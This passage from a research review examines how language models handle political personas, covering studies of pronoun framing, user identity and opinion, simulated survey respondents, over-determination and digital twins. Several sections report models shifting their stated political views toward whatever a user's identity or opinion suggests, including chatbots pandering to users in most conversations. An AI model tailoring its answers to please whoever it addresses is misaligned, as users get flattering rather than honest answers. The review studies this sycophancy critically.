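A better defence of their reading is that the model may have misunderstood the task. The prompt introduced Merz, presented a statement and asked for "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" without specifying whose opinion to give, so a model could reasonably have given his. The conservative-asker experiment described earlier avoided some of this ambiguity by asking for "your view", and the answers still shifted. The *GermanPartiesQA* results don't settle the question, because equal shifts could come from role-play in both conditions or from role-play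 in one and sycophancy in the other.

Newer models do not all treat the pronouns alike. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, scored models on 17 items from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which give one score from 0 to 10 for emotional concern and another for beliefs. They then introduced six professional roles, such as finance chief or employee of an environmental group, in both forms, and measured how far each moved the model from its baseline in the plane formed by the two scores. The average distances were:

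| Model | "You are" | "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

GPT-5.2 moved a little over half as far when the user claimed a role ("I am") as when the model was assigned one ("You are"), while Claude moved further when the user claimed the role. Yet by another measure in the same paper, the pronoun matters least for GPT-5.2, with a score of only 0.10. This measure is the distance between the average position of all the roles under "You are" and their average under "I am", so it can miss shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. For example, if "You are" moves the environmentalist up by 2 and the finance chief down by 2, and "I am" moves them up and down by 1, both averages stay at the baseline and the measure is zero, although "You are" has twice the effect. With only three models and six roles, the safest conclusion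 is that the pronoun matters for some models and has to be tested for each.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

The statement "I am Friedrich Merz" identifies the speaker and, to anyone familiar with German politics, also indicates roughly what he thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated identity from opinion in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 political dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and turn each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules bring 22% more investment in renewable energy and raise manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen instruction-tuned models then commented on every item in at most 200 words, and a panel of three models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

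Each model did this with no information about the user, with the user's identity, with the user's opinion, and with both. The identity was a paragraph describing one of nine groups from Pew's 2021 typology of Americans. The opinion was a first-person argument for one side. Opinions shown alone gave no clue to the writer's background, while those paired with an identity were written by GPT-4.1 in the voice of that group. For each kind of information, Fu and colleagues measured the gap between the furthest right and the furthest left it could move a model.

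The user's identity alone moved all thirteen models. The gap was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. The user's stated opinion nearly reversed this order, with gaps of 10.3 points for Llama and 8.3 for Mistral, while Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the opinion. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76. A test that uses only stated opinions would therefore rank Kimi among the most independent models, although it is among the easiest to sway with a description of the user.

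However, the prompt described each identity in detail. The paragraph on "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions their support for Donald Trump, their preference for military strength over diplomacy and their restrictive views on abortion. The prompt also told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with this background, which is close to an invitation to tailor it. The identity effects probably arise partly because the model followed that hint, and a bare "I'm a Republican" might have a smaller effect.

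When a model received both an identity and an opinion, its comments moved by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, depending on the model. The shifts from each cue alone added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. Fu and colleagues call the combination sub-additive because its effect is smaller than this sum. Part of the gap arises because the sum ignores the direction of each shift. If an identity moves a comment 4 points to the right and an opinion moves it 4 points to the left, the shifts would cancel out if they simply added, yet their sum is counted as 8. The result is more informative when both cues move the comment in the same direction. The combined shift was then 5.4 to 6.4 points, still less than the sum, but some of that gap could come from a ceiling effect, since the scale ends at 10, or from the different wording of the opinions. The experiment supports the modest claim that a second cue adds less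 than its effect alone would suggest, but it does not establish that models discount the cue.

### What an assigned role changes

The part of the study closest to a simulation gave five of the models a political persona. Each played a member of a left-wing, centrist or right-wing Pew group while commenting for users from the same three groups. Combining a persona with a user can show whether the persona reduces the user's influence on the model, which the separate "I am" and "You are" prompts could not show.

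Fu and colleagues divided the variance of the stance scores among its possible sources, and the table gives the percentage each explains. The last column is the interaction between persona and user, which would be large if, for example, right-wing personas ignored left-wing users and agreed with right-wing ones.

| Model | Assigned persona | User's identity | User's opinion | Persona × identity |
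|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 11.2 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

Differences between the dilemmas account for most of the remaining variance, 58 to 66% of the total. The persona clearly dominates in DeepSeek and Llama, while in o4-mini and Mistral the listener's identity explains more than the speaker's.

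The interactions are small for every model, and those between persona and opinion are smaller still, at 0.6% or less. In a separate analysis of how far users moved the models, whether a model had a persona explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variance. A persona therefore changes a model's starting position but does little to reduce how far users move it.

This matters when agents are told each other's identities. Suppose Carl's persona puts him at +5 on the scale, his opponent Dana's puts her at −5, and learning the other's party moves each of them 3 points towards the other. This leaves them at +2 and −2, so more than half of their disagreement disappears before either makes an argument. If Carl instead talks to a fellow Republican, a shift of the same size takes him to +8. An observer could easily mistake the first case for persuasion and the second for radicalisation in an echo chamber,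 although both would come from the model's tendency to accommodate whoever it addresses.

Applying these results from users to other agents is an extrapolation. Fu and colleagues put the identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, whereas Carl would read Dana's party in the transcript. The effects remained when they moved the identity into the user's message and the opinion into the system prompt, a check they ran on 30 items with one model for each kind of cue. They tested only single replies, so the effects might grow or fade over a debate. The scoring is also rough, since the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 comments written with both cues present.

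Hiding party labels may not prevent the effect. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with various political personas who never stated their ideology. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, which had no role to play. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90% of conversations. The shift was quick, and strongest for extreme personas.

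### Holding a position over several turns

A long role-play might also change a model's politics even when there is no user to please. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through twenty scenarios of four stages each. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime falls, but the character receives a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes private thoughts and a course of action. Three judge models rate the text on ten values, five liberal and five conservative, and the ratings combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

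The scores moved by an average of only 0.61 points from the first stage to the last, and the largest change for any model was a rightward move of 8.44 by Grok. Commitment, a rating from 0 to 5 of how firmly the text takes a side, rose from an average of 3.08 when the models answered direct political questions to 4.47 during the scenarios, with a peak of 4.75 at the stage that imposed a deadline. The models mostly became more emphatic about positions they already leaned towards.

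Seven of the eight models averaged between +19 and +39, left of centre, but the judges also gave +15.5 to a response written to be balanced, so part of that lean may come from the judges. Grok's position is uncertain because the paper reports its mean as both −7.81 and −22.7.

Khetan and Khetan assigned no political role, so they tested how stable a model's default stance is within a story. Their result is weak evidence about whether Carl would stay a Republican. The pressure also came from a fixed script rather than a partner who responded, which probably explains why these models kept their stance while the chatbots in *AI Pandering* shifted within a few turns.

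In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models played members of the European Parliament and predicted their votes, including after reading counterfactual debates. The study found a centre-left bias both in the predicted votes and in how well the models kept to a persona's position under those debates. Models followed the persona more closely when they could write freely before choosing an option, so the answer format affects both how well a model keeps to its role and what its default stance appears to be.

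### Personas that break the stereotype

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found in Pew data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They therefore tested models with "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending.

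Seven models (GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Tulu 2) were given personas that combined a political, racial or gender label with a stance, and wrote statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or the opposite one. For political personas, the models wrote in favour of the assigned stance 92.5% of the time when it fitted the label and 75.9% when it did not. The gap was smaller for race and gender, and averaged 9.7 points across all three categories.

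When the persona contained the stance but no political label, the rate was 91.6%. Adding a label that fit the stance raised the rate by about 1 point, while adding one that clashed with it lowered the rate by nearly 16. The models could argue for the position, but in a fair share of cases the word "liberal" overrode an explicit instruction about what this particular liberal believed.

The same study suggests caution in using audits to predict role-play. The models were easier to steer towards the side they had favoured in multiple-choice questions only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The models with preference training followed personas better than those without it, especially for stances typical of liberals and women, but their statements varied less, by up to 58.2% on one measure of diversity.

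Those models are now old, and the closest newer evidence comes from an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which some users held opinions that did not fit their group. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for the left-wing side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.9 and 6.8 points to the right. They responded to what such a person would usually think rather than to the opinion the user had just stated. In other models, the stated opinion usually outweighed the group's usual views.

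Stereotypes can also enter through traits that are not political. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), gender personas moved Gemini 2.5 Flash to the left on an economic scale, by 0.38 points for "non-binary", 0.30 for "man" and 0.22 for "woman", while Llama 3.3 barely reacted to gender. Most of Gemini's shift came from giving it any of these personas, and only the differences between them, at most 0.17 points, can reflect a stereotype about gender.

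## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Comparing personas with one another can reveal a stereotype, but checking whether simulated conservatives are more conservative than real ones requires real people's answers. Researchers therefore take an existing survey and build one persona from each respondent's profile. The model answers the survey questions in the role of each persona, and the researchers compare its answers with the real ones. Because the simulated sample has the same mix of ages, parties and incomes as the real one, a large difference between the answers must come from the model or the prompt.

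However, two real people with the same profile, such as 58-year-old Republican shopkeepers from Ohio, will disagree about many things, so Carl need not give the same answers as the particular man he is modelled on. We should expect a hundred simulated men with Carl's profile to differ from each other about as much as a hundred real ones do, and their opinions on different subjects to correlate about as strongly.

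### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including each person's age, race, income, ideology, party and interest in politics. For each respondent, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rated 16 groups, including the Republican Party and Muslims, about 30 times on the feeling thermometer. Real ratings existed for 11 of the groups.

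Across the whole sample, every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, a lenient standard because a standard deviation here is about 20 points. The order of the rated groups from coldest to warmest was also mostly right. When Bisbee and colleagues split the sample by party and race, they found errors of 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. Within these subgroups, simulated ratings varied far less than real ones.

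These faults matter to anyone who uses a simulation to plan a real study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether affective polarisation has grown since 2012, when the average gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other was 47.4 points. In the later ANES data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. The ChatGPT answers implied growth of 12.5 points and a standard deviation of 16.1. The number of people needed to detect a change rises with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. For an 80% chance of detecting the growth, the researcher would need 129 partisans based on the human figures, but only 16 based on the ChatGPT figures. A researcher who trusted the simulation and interviewed 16 real people would have roughly a 15% chance of detecting it.

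Simulated answers reproduced the relationships between traits and opinions less accurately than they reproduced average opinions. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to predict each thermometer rating from the traits in the persona, once with human answers and once with simulated ones. 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. Personas with only political traits were about as accurate as full personas, while those with only demographic traits were much less accurate for ratings of parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. Writing "I am" instead of "You are" in the persona reduced the exaggerated polarisation but increased the overall error.

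The results also changed over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran one simple prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model on 25 June. The June ratings were close to those from April. By July, the best-fitting line predicted a rating of 19 + 0.75x for a group rated x in April, so a group rated 20 in April would typically get 34, and one rated 80 would get 79. OpenAI kept the old version available only until September, so nobody could repeat the original experiment exactly after that.

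### Exaggerated and uniform at once

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models also put the parties too far apart and show too little disagreement within each one. These two errors are compatible, as an invented example shows.

Take a sample that is half Democrats and half Republicans, who rate something from 0 to 100. If the party averages are a gap g apart and the standard deviation within each party is s, the total variance is

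(g/2)² + s².

The first term comes from differences between the parties and the second from differences within them.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between party averages | 40 | 60 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 25 | 10 |
| Variance between parties | 400 | 900 |
| Variance within parties | 625 | 100 |
| Total variance | 1,025 | 1,000 |
| Share explained by party | 39% | 90% |

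The overall standard deviations are close, at 32.0 and 31.6, so a researcher who checked only the total spread would miss that the simulation has too few moderates and dissenters. If the ratings within each party follow a bell curve, about 21% of real Republicans are on the Democratic side of the midpoint between the parties, compared with about one in 740 simulated Republicans. The wider gap between the simulated parties offsets the missing variation within them.

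The same fault makes opinions on different subjects too easy to predict from one another. Suppose two issues are related only because each divides the parties. Their correlation is then the product of their correlations with party. The square of an issue's correlation with party is the share of its variance that party explains, so if party explains 39% of the variance on both issues, they correlate at 0.39, and if it explains 90%, they correlate at 0.90.

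### Too many ideologues

In November 2026, Bang, Kim and Min tested both effects on recent models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave each persona the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent to one of three American surveys. Across all models and surveys, the personas' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real respondents' answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

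Only one of the surveys had results for all three models. In that survey, 622 people answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table gives each simulated figure as a multiple of the human one.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
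| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two groups of real respondents in the same way, the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.20. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model of the three, differed most from real respondents on every measure. Its ratio of 7.56 also means that party explained at most 13% of the variance in the real answers, since no trait can explain more than 100%. Most real partisans therefore do not seem to take their views on veterans' care or bank regulation from their party.

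Bang and colleagues connect this to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, while only the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies. The simulated respondents resemble a public in which everyone is politically engaged.

GPT-6.1-Sol's extreme result may be partly due to a difference in procedure. The model answered all of a persona's questions in a single reply, so it could make later answers consistent with earlier ones, while the researchers read the answers of the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, one question at a time. Real respondents also answer a questionnaire in one sitting, so the procedure is not unfair, but because of the difference, we cannot conclude that more capable models are worse simulators. Consistency with earlier answers can't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma.

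### Adding differences that last

The obvious remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. All of them can weaken the excess correlations, but on Qwen they do so mainly by making the answers more random. For example, if two unrelated issues correlate at 0.6 among the simulated people, adding noise until half the variance in each answer is random lowers the correlation to 0.3. That may look realistic, but the underlying opinions are still as correlated as before.

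Under these remedies, Qwen's personas were less consistent than real people when asked the same questions again. Their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, even though no time had passed, compared with 8.1% for real respondents over ten days. When Bang and colleagues forced the personas' answers to be consistent, the excess correlations returned. The instruction about mixed views even reduced the variety within parties in every model and survey they tried.

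Their own remedy gives each persona lasting differences from its party without using the respondent's own answers. It randomly assigns each persona a level of political engagement (25% high, 35% moderate and 40% low) and decides how important each of six values, such as tradition or security, is to them. It then gives the less engaged personas random departures from the party line on specific issues. For example, a Democrat's persona might say that this person is "somewhat more conservative" on climate policy than others with similar politics.

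The program then raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This increases an option's chance from 50% to 97% when the alternatives are at 30% and 20%, so the persona gives the same answer nearly every time. The program also adjusts the simulated totals to match those of a separate half of the real respondents.

Bang and colleagues compared the simulated and human samples on the correlations between all 91 pairs of questions. With every method adjusted to be 90% as consistent as real people, the typical error per pair on Qwen was about 0.17 for the new personas and 0.23 for the best alternative. Two human samples differed by about 0.12. The new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model, although in two of them the advantage was small enough to be chance. When the researchers replaced the added traits with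 hobbies and daily routines, most of the benefit disappeared, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the improvement.

For GPT-6.1-Sol, the remedy clearly beat the alternatives when the program matched the totals for the whole population, but it did worse than the simple instruction about mixed views when the program also matched the totals within each party. GPT applied each departure to every question on its topic, so answers on the same topic became about twice as correlated as real ones. The departures also have no effect on topics that the persona does not mention, so if a researcher made Carl unusually worried about the climate, he would still express his party's usual views on immigration.

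Bang and colleagues also tested how strongly the personas respond to persuasion, using an experiment in which people read news items about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating government spending. The items shifted real people's ratings by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They shifted the ratings of Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64, and those of the improved personas by 0.39 before any numerical adjustment. Agents that overreact this much to one news item are likely to overreact to an opponent's argument too.

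### Over-determination

The excess correlations do not depend on party labels. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026), Suchecki and Florès matched simulated people to 14,000 respondents in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included the respondent's country, nine facts such as age and income, and the respondent's ratings of 21 personal values, but not party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. The models received each question in a separate conversation, so they had no access to their earlier answers.

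The models' answers to different questions were still too closely correlated. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent patterns would account for the correlations between the 15 questions, and found nearly ten for the human answers but only about five for each of the two models.

They call the underlying fault over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the model's answers far more strongly than the same facts determine real people's answers. To measure it, they used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 items in the persona, and separated the variance that the regression predicts from the rest. The table gives both parts as multiples of the total human variance, averaged over the questions.

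| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predicted | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Four fifths of the variance in real people's answers comes from things the persona leaves out, such as personal history, mood or a misread question. The models reproduce little of this variance. Asking the same question repeatedly adds little more, because the variance between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona does not predict.

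Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for a typical question, more than three quarters of the variation in human answers would have to be noise to explain why people are less predictable than GPT-5-mini. That much noise is implausible, so poor measurement is unlikely to be the only reason real answers are hard to predict.

They also stress that the simulated answers correlate only weakly with those of the matched individuals, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A low correlation is a fault in digital twins, which are meant to reproduce known individuals, but not in a simulated population. Two people with the same profile share only what the profile predicts, so their answers should correlate at about 0.19. A regression fitted to human answers, which always gives the typical answer for a profile, reaches 0.44. The models fall between these figures, as we would expect if they give their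 own imperfect version of the typical answer instead of answering like one person drawn from the group.

The models' average answers also differed from the human ones by about half a standard deviation (0.44 for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini). On 12 of the 15 questions, both models erred in the same direction. The simulated Europeans were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and more favourable to redistribution than real ones. They were also less religious and less keen on obedience in children. Most of this fits the default stance that audits find in models without a role, though the two models' answers differed on whether immigrants improve a country.

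Simulated answers also cluster more on a single option. The most popular answer to a question drew 30% of real respondents on average, but 46 to 47% of simulated ones. The difference was most extreme for political interest, where one in five real respondents said they were not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones. GPT-5-mini described 89% of its personas as "quite interested", an answer that only a third of real respondents gave. Simulations of political debate may therefore leave out the large group of people who have no interest in politics.

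When asked whether children should learn obedience, however, both models varied more than people did. The persona includes a rating of "doing what is told and following rules", which accounted for two thirds of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona predicts. The models generally gave most weight to the persona item closest in meaning to the question, whereas the best predictor of a real person's answer was often the country they lived in. Simulated answers will differ too much when the personas contain a near-copy of the question and too little when they contain nothing relevant. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential items from GPT-5-mini, the share of personas giving the most popular answer rose from 45% to 55%.

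Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that models' answers crowded the middle of the scale. Models chose the endpoints about 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. Models can still exaggerate party differences, since two groups can be too far apart on average while hardly anyone in either chooses the most extreme answer. The study also looked for indirect effects, in which one trait is linked to an outcome through another. The models' pooled answers showed four of seven such effects that the human data did not support, so a researcher could find a relationship that exists only in the simulation.

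### Predicting how a group divides

A researcher who only needs to know how a group's answers divide could ask the model for the percentages directly. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models largely in this way on 20 datasets covering surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires from more than 130 countries. Instruction-tuned models gave the percentages as text, for example 30% for option A and 70% for option B. For base models, they read the probability the model assigned to each option.

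The score compares the prediction with a uniform guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

Here P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform guess scores 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the dataset, because the denominator for a single question is zero when people divide evenly among the answers.

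In the earlier invented example, Democrats divide 50/30/10/10% across four options. The uniform guess is 0.30 away from this split. A prediction of 70/20/5/5% is 0.20 away and scores 33. A prediction that puts everyone on option 1 is 0.50 away and scores −67, even though option 1 is the most popular answer.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. Larger models did better within each family, but giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Scores were especially low for conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes. They also fell when the model had to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population, by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined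 by religious practice. Hu and colleagues deliberately picked questions that divide such groups, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Their most useful result comes from comparing 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions sorted by how much people disagree. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly. On questions with broad agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, vanished at an entropy of around 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. The Democrats' answers in the example have an entropy of 0.84, so tuning would slightly lower the score there.

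Hu and colleagues explain this alignment-simulation trade-off by the aims of the two kinds of training. Pretraining minimises the divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

where p is the distribution of the text people write and q is the model's. The sum becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, so the model has to make room for minority views. Preference training minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, D(q‖σ), where σ is the distribution of preferred replies. In that sum, the model incurs a penalty for giving replies that people dislike but little for leaving out replies they would have accepted, so it can settle on one popular answer.

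A statistical breakdown of the effect of tuning supports this account. Reduced variety accounts for a loss of 1.74 points, while other causes, probably a better grasp of instructions, account for a gain of 6.46 points. Tuning therefore still helps on average. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers obtained percentages differently from the tuned and base models. Bang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they reproduce it one persona at a time, so the loss may well be greater in simulations with agents.

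### When the model writes the persona

In all the matched designs, the persona comes from a real respondent. Many simulations have no such data, and the model invents most of the person. To see what this changes, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million personas with six open models, in four versions with increasing amounts of model-written content:

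- census data only, namely age, sex, race and state;
- the same with facts such as income and occupation, which the model chose, mostly from fixed categories;
- the same with personality, leisure and political views, which the model also filled in;
- a free description of the person, which the model wrote from the census data.

The personas then voted in simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. The census personas came closest to the real results. The more of a persona the model had written, the further left the vote moved, and with free-form descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in 2024. The vote also moved left for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data. The bias remained when one model wrote the personas and another voted as them.

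The shift also appeared in questions unrelated to elections. Personas with more model-written content preferred a cleaner car costing $35,000 to a dirtier one costing $25,000, valued the liberal arts over science and engineering, and would rather watch *La La Land* than *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results show only that the personas' tastes changed, not that they became less accurate. The persona descriptions also became steadily more positive as the model wrote more of them. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship.

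These elections have a problem that Argyle and colleagues tried to avoid by taking backstories from a representative survey. When the model fills in political views, it can skew the result by inventing too many Democrats, even if every persona then votes realistically. Li and colleagues did not separate this effect from the possibility that a warm, community-minded description makes any persona vote further left. A researcher could separate the two by fixing each party's share in advance and letting the model write only the rest of each persona.

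Extra detail is not harmful in itself. The personas that Bang and colleagues proposed were also much longer than a census profile, and they made the simulated public more realistic. But the researchers set the proportions for those personas and assigned the traits by random draw, whereas the model made those choices in the simulated elections that the Democrats swept.

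## Simulations of known individuals and the variety of simulated populations

Researchers can also base a simulated person on a real one. If Carl existed, he could give a long interview or answer several hundred survey questions, and the model would receive his answers instead of a paragraph about his age, job and party. The resulting agent is called a digital twin, and the model has less to fill in from its default stance or from stereotypes. The test is also stricter, because researchers can ask the real person and the twin the same new questions and compare their answers.

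### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists about people's lives and views, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, along with a 44-item personality test, five economic games for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the program put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told GPT-4o to imitate the participant.

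The interview agents matched participants' GSS answers 68.85% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time when asked again, so Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents given only age, gender, race and ideology reached 0.71, and agents given a paragraph that participants had written about themselves reached 0.70. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, normalised accuracy was still 0.79. In the economic games, however, the interview agents' errors were no smaller than those of the demographic agents.

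In late 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper, retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and reran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. On the other 150, the interview agents were right 69.4% of the time, and agents with both interview and survey answers were right 72.8%. The figure for the participants' own repeat answers was 79.5%.

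The revision also lowers one of the original's most striking results, the correlation between the sizes of the five experimental effects among the agents and among people. It was 0.98 in the 2024 version and is 0.68 for the same GPT-4o agents after a correction to the effect sizes of one experiment. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells AI twins of consumers, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

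### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They based their twins on *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions on their background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring algorithms or their willingness to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 took the same studies after receiving about 128,000 characters of each person's earlier answers.

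Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's and the person's answers, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
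|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation is above zero even when the model knows nothing about the person, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

The 500 answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on full data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full-data twins put the two people in the right order.

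The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without a persona (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stay too close to the model's default. The distances alone are weak evidence for this, because people's answers contain much random variation and two sets of answers from one model contain little. Even an excellent twin's answers might therefore be closer to another simulation's answers than to those of the person it represents.

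### Two ways to calculate a correlation

Park and colleagues' normalised accuracy of 0.85 and Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.2 make the two papers seem to disagree more than they do. Park and colleagues also reported correlations, of 0.78 for personality and 0.66 for the economic games, but they calculated one for each participant across traits or games, while Peng and colleagues calculated one for each outcome across participants.

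A high correlation of the first kind requires no knowledge of the individual. Write a person's answer to question q as m + d, where m is the average answer to that question and d is the person's departure from it. An agent that gives the average answer every time has a correlation with that person, across questions, of

√(Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(d))),

provided the departures are unrelated to the averages. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71. Yet the agent gives everybody the same answers, so it cannot tell any two people apart, and Peng and colleagues would score it 0.

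The supplement to Park and colleagues' paper also gives correlations across people for the GPT-4o agents. The correlations are between 0.35 and 0.68 for the five personality traits. For the five games, they are between 0.03 and 0.12, below the average in the mega-study.

The remaining difference comes largely from how far the questions are from the personal data. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions usually reveals their politics, so the interview agents' answers correlated with people's at 0.84 for political views and 0.71 for party. The correlation was only 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted, and 0.14 for spending on roads. The twins in the mega-study mostly faced questions that were similarly far from their data. They also looked impressive on closer questions. In their first test, on questions held back from the original survey, their accuracy was 72%, or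 88% of people's own consistency. But that test did not compare them with demographic personas, which might have done nearly as well.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) points out that human answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how closely any twin can match them. A correlation of 0.2 should therefore not be judged against a perfect 1. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus answers from up to 650 other people to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had none of those other people's answers, did as well as the model trained on answers from about 180 people.

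### Best guesses make a narrow sample

A researcher may want a simulated twin that predicts what one person will say, or a thousand twins that differ from one another as people do. The revised paper by Park and colleagues shows how these aims differ. The table compares the Opus 5.5 agents with people on the General Social Survey (GSS) and includes a conventional machine-learning model that received the survey answers and demographics.

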